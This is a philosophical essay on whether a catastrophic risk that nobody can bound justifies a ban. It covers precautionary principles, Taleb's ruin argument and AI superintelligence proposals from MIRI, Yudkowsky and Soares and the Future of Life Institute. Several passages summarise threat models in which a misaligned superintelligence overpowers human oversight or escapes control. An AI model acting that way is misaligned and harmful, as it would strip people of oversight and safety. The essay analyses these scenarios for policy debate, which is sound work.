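# Does a catastrophic risk that no one can bound justify a ban? Precautionary reasoning under deep uncertainty

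## What the argument for prohibition says, and the terms it uses

Precautionary reasoning concerns activities that people have some reason to fear but nobody has proved harmful. Its best-known form is the precautionary principle, a family of principles that has spread through international environmental agreements since the 1980s. Under the weaker versions, lack of proof of harm does not excuse inaction, while under the stronger ones, whoever wants to go ahead must first show that the activity is safe. Most early disputes were about pollutants, fisheries and genetically modified crops. Precautionary reasoning becomes harder when the feared harm is a catastrophe, meaning a harm so large or irreversible that society could not recover from it, with human extinction as the extreme case.

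Precautionary reasoning spread beyond environmental law long ago. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces its extension to public health and to dangerous technologies in general, then discusses the threat from artificial intelligence. Its most contested application is now the proposed ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. A draft treaty reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would bar states from developing such systems and from permitting work that materially advances toward them. The draft's reason for the second, wider ban is precautionary: "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

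### The argument

Stripped of any particular technology, the argument for prohibition runs as follows.

1. This activity might cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can show that the probability of its doing so is below *t*.
3. Governments should prohibit any activity that might cause a catastrophe, unless somebody can show that the probability is below *t*.
4. So governments should prohibit this activity.

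The letter *t* stands for the actionable threshold, which is the probability of catastrophe at or above which, on a given view, somebody has to take preventive action. It might be one in a hundred or one in a million, and which figure to choose is a separate dispute. A prohibition is a rule forbidding the activity, either permanently or until someone meets a stated condition. Premise 3 has an "unless" clause, so it calls for the second kind, usually called a moratorium. This matches practice fairly well. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, observes that policy proposals based on the principle often seek to delay an activity until its risks and benefits are clear enough and someone has shown them to be acceptable.

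The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premises 1 and 2 concern the world and the state of the evidence. Premise 3 is a norm, and no amount of evidence about danger can establish it. The same gap between danger and policy appears in the debate over Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central claim is that building superintelligence with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that even if this is true, the case for an immediate treaty also requires that a treaty be the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must enact it now. The paper argues that the book defends these two further claims far less fully than its central one.

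If "might" in premise 1 means only that nobody can rule the catastrophe out, almost any activity satisfies the premise, so it doesn't help decide which activities to ban. Many defenders of precaution therefore want stronger grounds, such as a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen.

### Estimates, bounds and missing numbers

People who favour a ban tend to move between three statements about probability: "my credence is above *t*", "nobody can show it is below *t*", and "no probability can be given at all". Only the second is premise 2.

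A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who says "my credence is above *t*" is reporting a best estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several such estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at all tasks. Anyone who holds such a credence and sets *t* at 1% already has a reason to act, without having to ask what anyone can demonstrate about the risk.

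"Nobody can show it is below *t*" is a claim about a bound, which is a justified statement that a probability is no higher than a given figure. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio similarly objects that those who dismiss the danger have no method for demonstrably controlling even current general-purpose AI systems. His objection would hold even if he thought disaster extremely unlikely.

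The claim that no probability can be given at all is more radical. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes such a case, in which the possible harm is suffering in AI systems. The usual precautionary rule is to take protective measures once the probability of sentience passes a threshold. But researchers disagree about what counts as a marker of consciousness, how to weight the markers and whether they apply to AI. People can't apply the rule with confidence if they can't confidently say which side of the threshold a system falls on.

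The radical claim that no probability can be given supports premise 2, because nobody could then show that the probability is below *t*. But it also undermines any appeal to experts' probability estimates. An advocate cannot consistently cite Bengio's 20% and also claim that no number here means anything.

An invented example shows how far an estimate and a bound can come apart. A firm wants to release an engineered soil bacterium, and a microbiologist has to judge whether it could wipe out the world's cereal crops. She knows of two accounts of what will happen. According to one, the bacterium dies out within a season and the probability of disaster is 1 in 100,000. According to the other, it passes its new gene to wild relatives and the probability is 10%. After thirty years in the field she is 99% confident that it will die out. Her credence in disaster is therefore

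0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

The regulator now asks her to show that the probability is below 1%, and she can't. A colleague with similar experience gives the gene-transfer account a weight of 20%, which puts his credence at about 2%. The firm's greenhouse trials can't show which of them is right, because the greenhouse contains no wild relatives. Any weight above roughly 10% puts the probability over the limit. To demonstrate the bound, she would need evidence strong enough to bring every reasonable colleague below that weight. She has only her own judgement, though it may well be right.

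If *t* is 1%, a rule based on her credence permits the release and premise 3 forbids it, though the bacterium and the evidence are the same in both cases.

An unbounded risk is one whose probability nobody has shown to lie below the threshold *t*. The loss itself can be finite, as the loss of the world's cereals would be. If a loss were infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero would give an infinite expected loss. The threshold would then serve no purpose, because even a proven chance of one in a trillion would be too high. Pascal's wager works this way, since the bare possibility of eternal suffering is supposed to settle what one should believe. The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar result without the arithmetic. In Munthe's account, he proposed a moral ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however unlikely. The argument for prohibition, by contrast, accepts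 that some probability is low enough, which is why a ban under premise 3 can end.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In ordinary speech, a risk is anything bad that might happen. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly, for situations in which the probabilities are known. Stefánsson's example in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* is European roulette, where a bet on a single number wins with probability 1/37. A bet on a football match is a decision under uncertainty. The gambler can list the possible results but cannot know how likely it is that a midfielder will be sent off. With some new technologies, even the list of possible results is incomplete. Stefánsson cites solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), which may well have consequences that nobody has thought of yet.

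Stefánsson calls this last situation unawareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it ignorance, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports "decision under ignorance" as a term for cases where the possible outcomes may be familiar but there is no information about their probabilities. The meaning of "ignorance" therefore depends on the source. Many policy writers prefer the broader term deep uncertainty, for situations where people cannot agree on or justify the probabilities, the models or even the list of possible outcomes.

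Pure cases of risk are rare. According to Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the only clear-cut ones are textbook devices such as dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair, and people who treat a real decision as one under risk have chosen to simplify it. This matters for premise 2 because the estimate and the bound are the same number at the roulette table but differ under uncertainty, as they did for the microbiologist. Decision theorists sometimes write partial knowledge of this kind as an interval, and her view and her colleague's together span 0.1% to 2%. With *t* at 1%, the threshold falls inside the interval, so the probability has not been shown to be either above or below it. When the list of outcomes is incomplete, a bound would have to cover ways of failing that nobody has described.

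### From the World Charter for Nature to Wingspread

Premise 3 has precursors in international documents, though they differ more than the shared label "precautionary" suggests. The closest is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). Under paragraph 11(b), proponents of activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature" must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed."

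That would justify a ban. But commentators often quote the closing words alone, which makes the Charter look more sweeping than it is. MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (2004), puts them first in a list of nine formulations and takes them to require a halt to every activity whose hazards are not fully understood. His quotation also changes "should" to the stronger "shall". The full paragraph applies only to activities already likely to pose a significant risk. Premise 1 covers any activity that *might* cause a catastrophe, so on that point it is broader than the Charter.

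Ten years later governments adopted a much milder text, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not treat gaps in the science as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". Principle 15 contains no ban, and *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that, read strictly, it does not require any measure at all. A company that takes no precautions complies with the wording as long as it defends itself on some ground other than scientific uncertainty, such as expense. An advocate of prohibition can therefore use Principle 15 to answer "wait until we are sure", but not to show that prohibition is the right response.

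The Wingspread statement is harder to place because it calls for precautionary measures, which Rio does not, but leaves open which ones. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on it in January 1998 at a meeting reported in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They held that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also held that the proponent of the activity should bear the burden of proof, and that the alternatives examined should include "no action". Turner and Hartzell point out that a precautionary measure may mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its size or arranging in advance to repair it.

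MacLeod argues that the burden of proof does not settle the matter in favour of abstaining, because shifting the burden is different from restricting the activity. He seems to be right, since a burden of proof has practical consequences only once somebody has decided what happens while it remains unmet. The Charter's default is that the activity waits, but the Wingspread statement has no default. Premise 3 in effect joins the Wingspread burden to the Charter's default and adds a numerical threshold that appears in neither.

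### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson proposed in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a condition on the harm, a condition on what people know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), adopts this scheme, calls it the "tripod", and treats each part as adjustable. One of his sample versions bans any activity that could possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another applies only when there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and it requires only a substitute where one is feasible. In his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson states the scheme as a conditional: if both conditions hold, decision-makers ought to enact the remedy.

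In the argument for prohibition, the harm is a catastrophe and the remedy is a ban. Its knowledge condition, premise 2, is unusual because it holds when nobody has demonstrated safety. Most knowledge conditions in this literature require a positive finding, such as a precedent or some evidence. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a version that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism leading to catastrophe. Manson's review does include a condition similar to premise 2, that nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the technology does *not* cause the effect. Once premise 1 is in place, lack of knowledge is enough to trigger the ban.

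The main positions differ on this condition and on what should follow from it. Those who would prohibit an activity until someone has shown it is safe accept the argument as it stands. Munthe describes their general idea as a reason to prevent a potentially very harmful activity unless someone has shown that it does not impose too serious risks. Supporters of a threshold norm replace the missing bound with an estimate and require action once a credence, or a range of credences, reaches *t*.

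Others use no fixed trigger. Some compare expected gains with expected losses, considering together the size of the harm, its probability and the losses a ban would cause. They favour prohibition when the probability of catastrophe exceeds the break-even point, at which proceeding and prohibiting have equal expected value. Others hold that under deep uncertainty one should choose without probabilities. Maximin, for instance, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest.

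Finally, some critics reject precaution as a guide, mainly because they think its strong versions forbid everything, including precautions. The best known of these critics is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Munthe says Sunstein regards standard cost-benefit analysis, which essentially maximises expected utility, as the only alternative.

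## The case for prohibiting until safety has been shown

Someone who accepts premise 3 as it stands wants to prohibit activities that might cause a catastrophe until their promoters have shown them to be safe. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors give the fullest defence of this view in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public at large unless it is scientifically near-certain to be safe. For most dangers they recommend weighing costs and benefits, and they reserve the ban for "ruin", a loss so complete that the system suffering it cannot recover, which for a whole society is a catastrophe.

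### Why small chances of ruin add up

A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but if he loses all of it he has to stop playing, however good his next hand would have been. Mathematicians call a state that can't be left an absorbing barrier. Taleb and colleagues add that destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because it also removes everything that would have come afterwards.

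The next step is that people seldom take a risk only once. Anyone who accepts a small chance of ruin because it is small will have the same reason to accept the next one. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one ruin is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 1 in 1,000 and *n* = 1,000, this gives

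1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632, or about 63%.

If each independent exposure carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin is 9.5% after 100 exposures and above 99.99% after 10,000. For any fixed chance per exposure above zero, the cumulative chance approaches certainty as the exposures continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

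The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on *p* staying constant. Suppose people learn from each exposure and halve the risk every time, starting from 1 in 1,000. The chance of ruin over an endless series is then only about 0.2%. If an activity happens only once, *n* is 1 and the formula gives *p*. The firm that wanted to release an engineered soil bacterium could fairly say that the argument about accumulating risk doesn't apply to its single release.

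The regulator is in a different position, because she applies the same threshold to every applicant. If she approves a thousand unrelated projects, each with a chance of ruin just under 1 in 1,000, she accepts a total risk of nearly 63%. To keep the total at 1%, she would have to set *t* at about 1 in 100,000 per project. The more exposures a society expects, the lower the threshold has to be, so accumulation is a good reason for a low threshold, though not for a threshold of zero.

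Taleb and colleagues use a separate argument for a threshold of zero. They measure harm by adding up destruction over time, and because ruin lasts forever, they treat its harm as infinite. As in Pascal's wager, infinite harm rules out any threshold above zero. But they don't apply this threshold consistently. They regard scratching one's nose as safe because the earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, and they describe a rise in the probability of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30 as "not quite worrisome". Since they too treat some probabilities of ruin as low enough to accept, it seems fairer to read them as defending premise 3 with a very small *t*.

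### What ignorance adds

Two of their other points survive without the infinity, and these are the ones that turn ignorance itself into a ground for a ban.

One argument for prohibiting first is that evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. Doctors discovered that the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects because it had harmed children, and governments then withdrew it. The harm was terrible, but medicine could learn from it. Nobody can discover in the same way that an activity ends civilisation. Regulators usually wait for evidence of harm, and that approach fails for the most serious risks.

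Doubt about the models also favours caution. Suppose a food system can absorb any shock up to three standard deviations worse than normal. If shocks follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of them exceed that limit. If the true standard deviation is 50% larger than the modellers estimated, the same limit is only two standard deviations away, and about 2.3% of shocks exceed it, roughly seventeen times as many. Unusually good years become more common too, but they can't help a system that has already collapsed. Taleb and colleagues therefore think that people who distrust climate models should want stricter climate policies.

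Their calculation assumes that doubt widens the range of outcomes without moving its centre. That is reasonable when the doubt is about a model whose average results are reassuring. It is less reasonable when the only reason to fear an activity is a speculative theory, because doubting the theory may lower the estimated danger as well as make the estimate less certain. The argument is therefore much stronger against a promoter who says "our model shows this is safe" than as a reason to take every alarming hypothesis seriously.

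### Reactors and modified crops

If lack of knowledge always justified a ban, nobody could do anything new. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by first asking whether the harm could spread. Epidemics and banking crises spread from one place to another, whereas someone who crosses the road carelessly may die without making other pedestrians careless. Taleb and colleagues argue that scientists can often tell whether harm could spread through a connected system even when they can't say how likely it is to begin.

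They add a statistical test of whether the harm is "fat-tailed", meaning that a single extreme case can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth is fat-tailed, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together, whereas no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. When harm is fat-tailed, a long record of small losses is a poor guide to how large a loss could be. They would apply the ban only where harm is both systemic and fat-tailed, and let people take calculated risks elsewhere.

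Nuclear power, on this view, mostly stays outside the ban. A meltdown can devastate a region, but physicists and engineers have studied the hazard at length and its reach falls far short of the globe, so governments can weigh costs against benefits. The exemption covers only small quantities. If nuclear power grew large enough for its harms to become global, Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle to it as well. (Taleb discloses that a nuclear industry association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, paid him for lecturing in 2011.)

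Genetically modified crops fall under the ban even in small amounts, because plants reproduce. A modified crop can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers also plant single varieties over huge areas, so an error in one variety affects all those areas at once, as when blight destroyed Ireland's genetically uniform potatoes in the 1840s. Taleb and colleagues report that by 2014 almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified.

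Taleb and colleagues reject the two usual defenses of genetically modified crops, that farmers have been altering plants for thousands of years and that people have now eaten modified ones for decades without disaster. They argue that traditional breeders worked slowly and locally, so a harmful variety died out before it spread far, whereas an engineer can move a gene from a fish to a tomato and farmers can plant the result across a continent. They also argue that the good record doesn't show the crops are safe, comparing it to surviving a round of Russian roulette.

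They are largely right about the record. Farmers have grown modified crops commercially for about thirty years. Even if the chance of disaster were an appalling 1% a year, thirty years without one would occur about 74% of the time (0.99^30). A clean record that short can't by itself put a low upper limit on the annual risk.

On breeding, though, the defenders have the better case. Modern conventional breeding is not much like the slow, local selection that Taleb and colleagues describe. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to induce random mutations since the first half of the twentieth century, and farmers have planted new conventional varieties over vast areas within a few seasons. Taleb and colleagues concede that monoculture is a potential global danger even without genetic engineering. If fast, uniform planting is what makes the harm systemic, the rule also applies to much of ordinary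 agriculture, and singling out modified crops requires a further reason.

A gene that reached every maize field on earth would be a systemic exposure, but it would cause ruin only if it destroyed the food supply faster than farmers could switch to other seed or other crops. Taleb and colleagues don't describe how that would happen. They would answer, correctly, that the worst dangers are the ones nobody has described. But then a "suspected" risk is just one that nobody can rule out, and premise 1 no longer distinguishes some risks from others. The imaginary bacterium differs from real crops because somebody could explain how it would wipe out cereals.

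Some advocates of genetically modified crops also argue that they reduce hunger. Taleb and colleagues answer that hunger results mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that Americans burn over 40% of their corn crop as ethanol. That answer addresses what society would lose from a ban, but it doesn't show that the crops are more dangerous.

Whether harm can spread is a useful test for deciding which activities should require proof of safety, but it does much less to show that a particular activity could end in ruin.

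### The Statement on Superintelligence

Taleb and colleagues wrote about crops and reactors, but people who want to ban superintelligent AI reason in similar ways. Some say the danger is high, and others say nobody has shown it to be low. Only the second group is making the argument discussed here.

The broadest of the proposals is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute counts more than 134,000 signatures so far. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, a single sentence that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done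 safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

The sentence contains no probability. The first condition is close to premise 3, but it requires agreement among scientists instead of a numerical bound. Scientists must agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. If one laboratory discovered a sound method and its competitors ignored it, the condition would remain unmet.

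The second condition, public support, has nothing to do with ruin. The ban would continue even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, as long as the public didn't want it. There may be good democratic reasons for that, but they don't follow from the accumulation formula or the irreversibility of extinction.

The signatories give different reasons for supporting the same text, and they disagree on whether it is a ban. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official, bases his case on what developers don't know. Until they know that such a technology cannot escape human control, he says, "it must not be unleashed." The computer scientist Stuart Russell denies that the proposal is a ban "in the usual sense". He describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction,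 so his argument includes an estimate of the risk. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The dispute makes little practical difference, because development would stop either way until somebody met the conditions.

Some appeals to precaution do not call for AI development to stop in the meantime. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) starts from the possibility that general intelligence is an evolutionary liability and concludes that AI developers should have to show the risks are manageable, but it insists that the precautionary principle is "not an absolute prohibition". Like the Wingspread statement, it assigns the burden of proof without saying what developers may do before they meet it.

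### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a prediction of disaster. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* divides their central claim into four parts: developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques; the resulting system will not be aligned with human survival; it will overpower human oversight; and the first lethal failure will be final. If all four are true, building superintelligence will end in disaster, and people can object to it without relying on a rule about unproven safety.

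In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a government that sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They say some state might be reckless enough to take that gamble, but they think it misdescribes the situation, because theory and evidence imply that building superintelligence "would straightforwardly be global suicide." They cite ignorance mainly as a reason to ban even steps towards superintelligence.

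Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not want the ban to last forever. In "Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are "fully on board" with humanity eventually building smarter-than-human AI.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. The blogger who wrote it still takes the risk seriously, and *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to him, quotes his description of the situation as "very dire". A Lawfare review calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

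That seems a fair criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim of near-certainty, but it doesn't support rejecting a ban altogether. If nobody can settle how hard alignment is or whether a takeover would succeed, it will be difficult to show that the probability of catastrophe is below 1%. The reviewer's open questions therefore support premise 2.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to which Yudkowsky and Soares belong, shares their pessimism. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. The treaty that MIRI researchers drafted in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, addresses governments that don't share this view. It still argues from an estimate, but a much lower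 one. It says a 10% chance of extinction would be enough, since the nuclear industry already takes stringent measures against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

The argument for limiting training is different. Nobody knows at what scale of training an AI system becomes dangerous, so the draft sets its limit conservatively. It would prohibit any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed maximum, and no catastrophe followed.

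Because methods improve, it makes sense to set the limit below the amount of computation that developers have already used without catastrophe. The draft cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations would achieve three years from now what 2.7 × 10^25 achieve today. Nobody knows whether this margin is too wide or too narrow, and for MIRI that uncertainty is the reason to have one.

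The suggested conditions for lifting the halt also concern what people can demonstrate. They include years of success in alignment research, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting these conditions might take decades. Until then, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the parties would review the agreement every three years, and any state could withdraw on twelve months' notice.

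MIRI therefore uses an estimate of the risk to argue for a halt, and the lack of a bound on that risk to decide how strict the halt should be and how long it should last. Someone who put the risk nearer 1% than 10% could reject the first argument and still find the second persuasive.

### The calls of 2026

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) comes closest to arguing purely from missing knowledge. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says governments should pursue a ban because "there is no technical solution in sight" that would keep humanity in control. He cites Dario Amodei's remark that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. He also mentions extinction warnings from Nobel laureates and AI executives, but attaches no figure to them. The warnings make premise 1 credible, and the rest of the argument relies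 on the lack of a solution. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he made the point about evidence arriving too late by urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

That same week, American lawmakers introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The lack of a bound can't justify a permanent ban, because premise 3 supports only a moratorium. To justify it, one would need the further claim that nobody will ever show that the probability is below *t*, or a different objection to superintelligence.

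The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also claims that permanent control of AI is impossible. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how experts argue about AI risk, he reasons that existential risks allow no second chance, and that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. He adds that nobody has ever done this, and that formal verification never reaches 100% certainty for systems that modify themselves.

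Yampolskiy requires a guarantee, but premise 3 requires only a bound. Aircraft software has bugs, but regulators still certify aircraft because they can show that the chance of a fatal failure is small enough. Yampolskiy gives good reasons to doubt that *t* could be zero for a superintelligent system. To show that the ban should never end, he would have to argue that no one can bring the probability below one in a thousand, or whatever figure society chooses. That doesn't follow from the impossibility of perfect software.

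### From "no second chance" to "no first try"

Several of these writers say that a catastrophe would be final and quickly conclude that nobody should take the first step. Prince Harry, who signed the *Statement*, says, "There is no second chance." Whether this argument justifies a ban depends on whether any possibility of catastrophe is enough or the probability must exceed some threshold.

A hypothetical case suggests that the argument for a ban needs a figure for the probability of catastrophe. A laboratory can release an engineered mosquito that will end malaria, a disease that kills roughly 600,000 people a year. The release has a proven one-in-a-quadrillion (10^−15) chance of leading to human extinction. Even if the victims include ten trillion future people, the expected loss is a hundredth of a life. Refusing the release would be very hard to defend, even though it is irreversible.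 A rule forbidding any possibility of ruin would not help, because leaving malaria alone presumably carries some minute chance of ruin too.

Finality also makes the loss larger, which is a reason to set *t* lower, and it removes the usual means of finding mistakes. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the second problem with a probe that flew for 330 days and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers build each probe for a new mission, so each can fail in a new way, and nobody can go out and repair it.

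This is a reason to expect a high *p* on a first attempt and to doubt any bound that rests on experience with earlier systems. But according to a comment on the same essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. Christiano accepts that some failures would be final but expects a good deal of useful trial and error beforehand. If he is right, *p* may fall before anyone makes the critical attempt, and researchers may eventually be able to bound it. A moratorium could give them time to look for that bound.

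The best argument from the finality of extinction is probably that delay keeps more options open, which is an advantage when people expect to learn something. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* observes that a country that joins a treaty could later withdraw and resume development, and a country that stays out could still join later. Neither choice exists after an extinction. But delay also means forgoing medical and scientific benefits, and a country might lose ground to its rivals, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium that would serve states' own interests. Many people would accept these losses to avoid a one-in-ten risk, but nobody would accept them to avoid a one-in-a-quadrillion risk.

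The argument from "no second chance" to "no first try" therefore needs a value for *t*, such as the 2% "Faust parameter" in one proposal. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence have said more about what risk is too high than about what is low enough. MIRI rules out 10%, and Yudkowsky and Soares would call a state reckless for accepting 5%. None of them says whether a demonstrated bound of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough.

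## The case for acting once the probability of catastrophe passes a threshold

Supporters of a threshold norm first set a probability, *t*, which most advocates of requiring proof leave unspecified. Under the norm, people may ignore far-fetched dangers but must act once their credence in a catastrophe reaches *t*.

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology humanity might not survive within a decade, they should urgently study the danger and invest in precautions. He leaves open what form the precautions should take, so passing his threshold does not by itself justify a ban. His 1% is also the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If the technology, once developed, had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%, well below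 a threshold *t* of 1%.

Estimates this low are hard to test. In a comment on Chappell's essay, Yarrow Bouchard objects that nobody can falsify a claim such as "there is a 2% chance of superintelligence within ten years". If ten years pass without superintelligence, someone who said 2% and someone who said 0.002% can both believe they were right. This matters for a threshold norm because, with *t* at 1%, those two people would receive opposite instructions.

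### Why precaution needs a floor

Almost any action could lead to disaster. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start a world war. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that he runs some risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. He puts that risk above 10^−30, and concludes that a new AI model with a 10^−30 chance of ending civilisation would hardly be worth worrying about.

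Defenders of precaution mostly agree that it needs some limit on how unlikely a harm may be. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, quote Munthe's explanation that without one, "even the most trivial activity" would fall under the principle. They report wide support for combining precaution with the de minimis principle, which lets decision-makers ignore probabilities below some small figure. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, describes two ways to set the limit. A defender of precaution can ignore small *differences* in catastrophic risk between two options, or can accept any catastrophic risk below a certain level. Without either, the slightest increase in the risk could outweigh any benefit.

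The probability below which people may ignore a risk need not equal *t*. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient who takes a drug with dangerous side effects has considered the risk and accepted it for the benefit, whereas someone who applies a de minimis rule leaves the risk out of the deliberation. So a government could ignore risks below one in a billion, require action above 1%, and weigh costs and benefits in between.

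Some writers describe the threshold without giving a number. According to *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, Jonathan Birch, who writes about sentience in animals and AI, looks for a chance of sentience that would be "irresponsible to ignore". This avoids false precision, though people who disagree about a ban will probably also disagree about what is irresponsible. The precautions in that debate are also limited to measures that require fairly little sacrifice. A ban on a whole technology would usually require more, so a threshold low enough to justify monitoring may be too low to justify a ban.

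### Acting on a range

A threshold norm is easy to apply to a single credence. Under deep uncertainty, people often have a range of credences and need to know which part of it to compare with the threshold *t*.

Suppose a government's advisers can agree only that an activity's probability of causing a catastrophe lies between 0.01% and 10%, and *t* is 1%. The government could act if the top of the range exceeds *t*, if the middle does, or only if the bottom does. "Middle" is ambiguous as well. The arithmetic midpoint is

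(0.01% + 10%) / 2 ≈ 5%,

while the geometric midpoint, which lies halfway between the two figures in orders of magnitude, is

√(0.0001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0032, or about 0.32%.

| Part of the range that counts | Figure to compare with 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | Act |
| Arithmetic midpoint | 5% | Act |
| Geometric midpoint | 0.32% | Don't act |
| Bottom | 0.01% | Don't act |

If nobody can show that the probability of catastrophe is below 1%, the government knows only that the top of the probability range is above 1%. With a 1% threshold, that is enough for the government to act if the rule uses the top of the range. If the rule uses the bottom, the activity's opponents would have to show that the probability is at least 1%. A rule that uses the geometric midpoint also requires a figure for the bottom, which would have to be above 0.1% if the top were 10%.

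Using the arithmetic midpoint usually leads to the same decision as using the top of the range. The midpoint is always at least half the top, so any range that extends above 2% triggers action, however low the other end is. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the top is between 1% and 2%.

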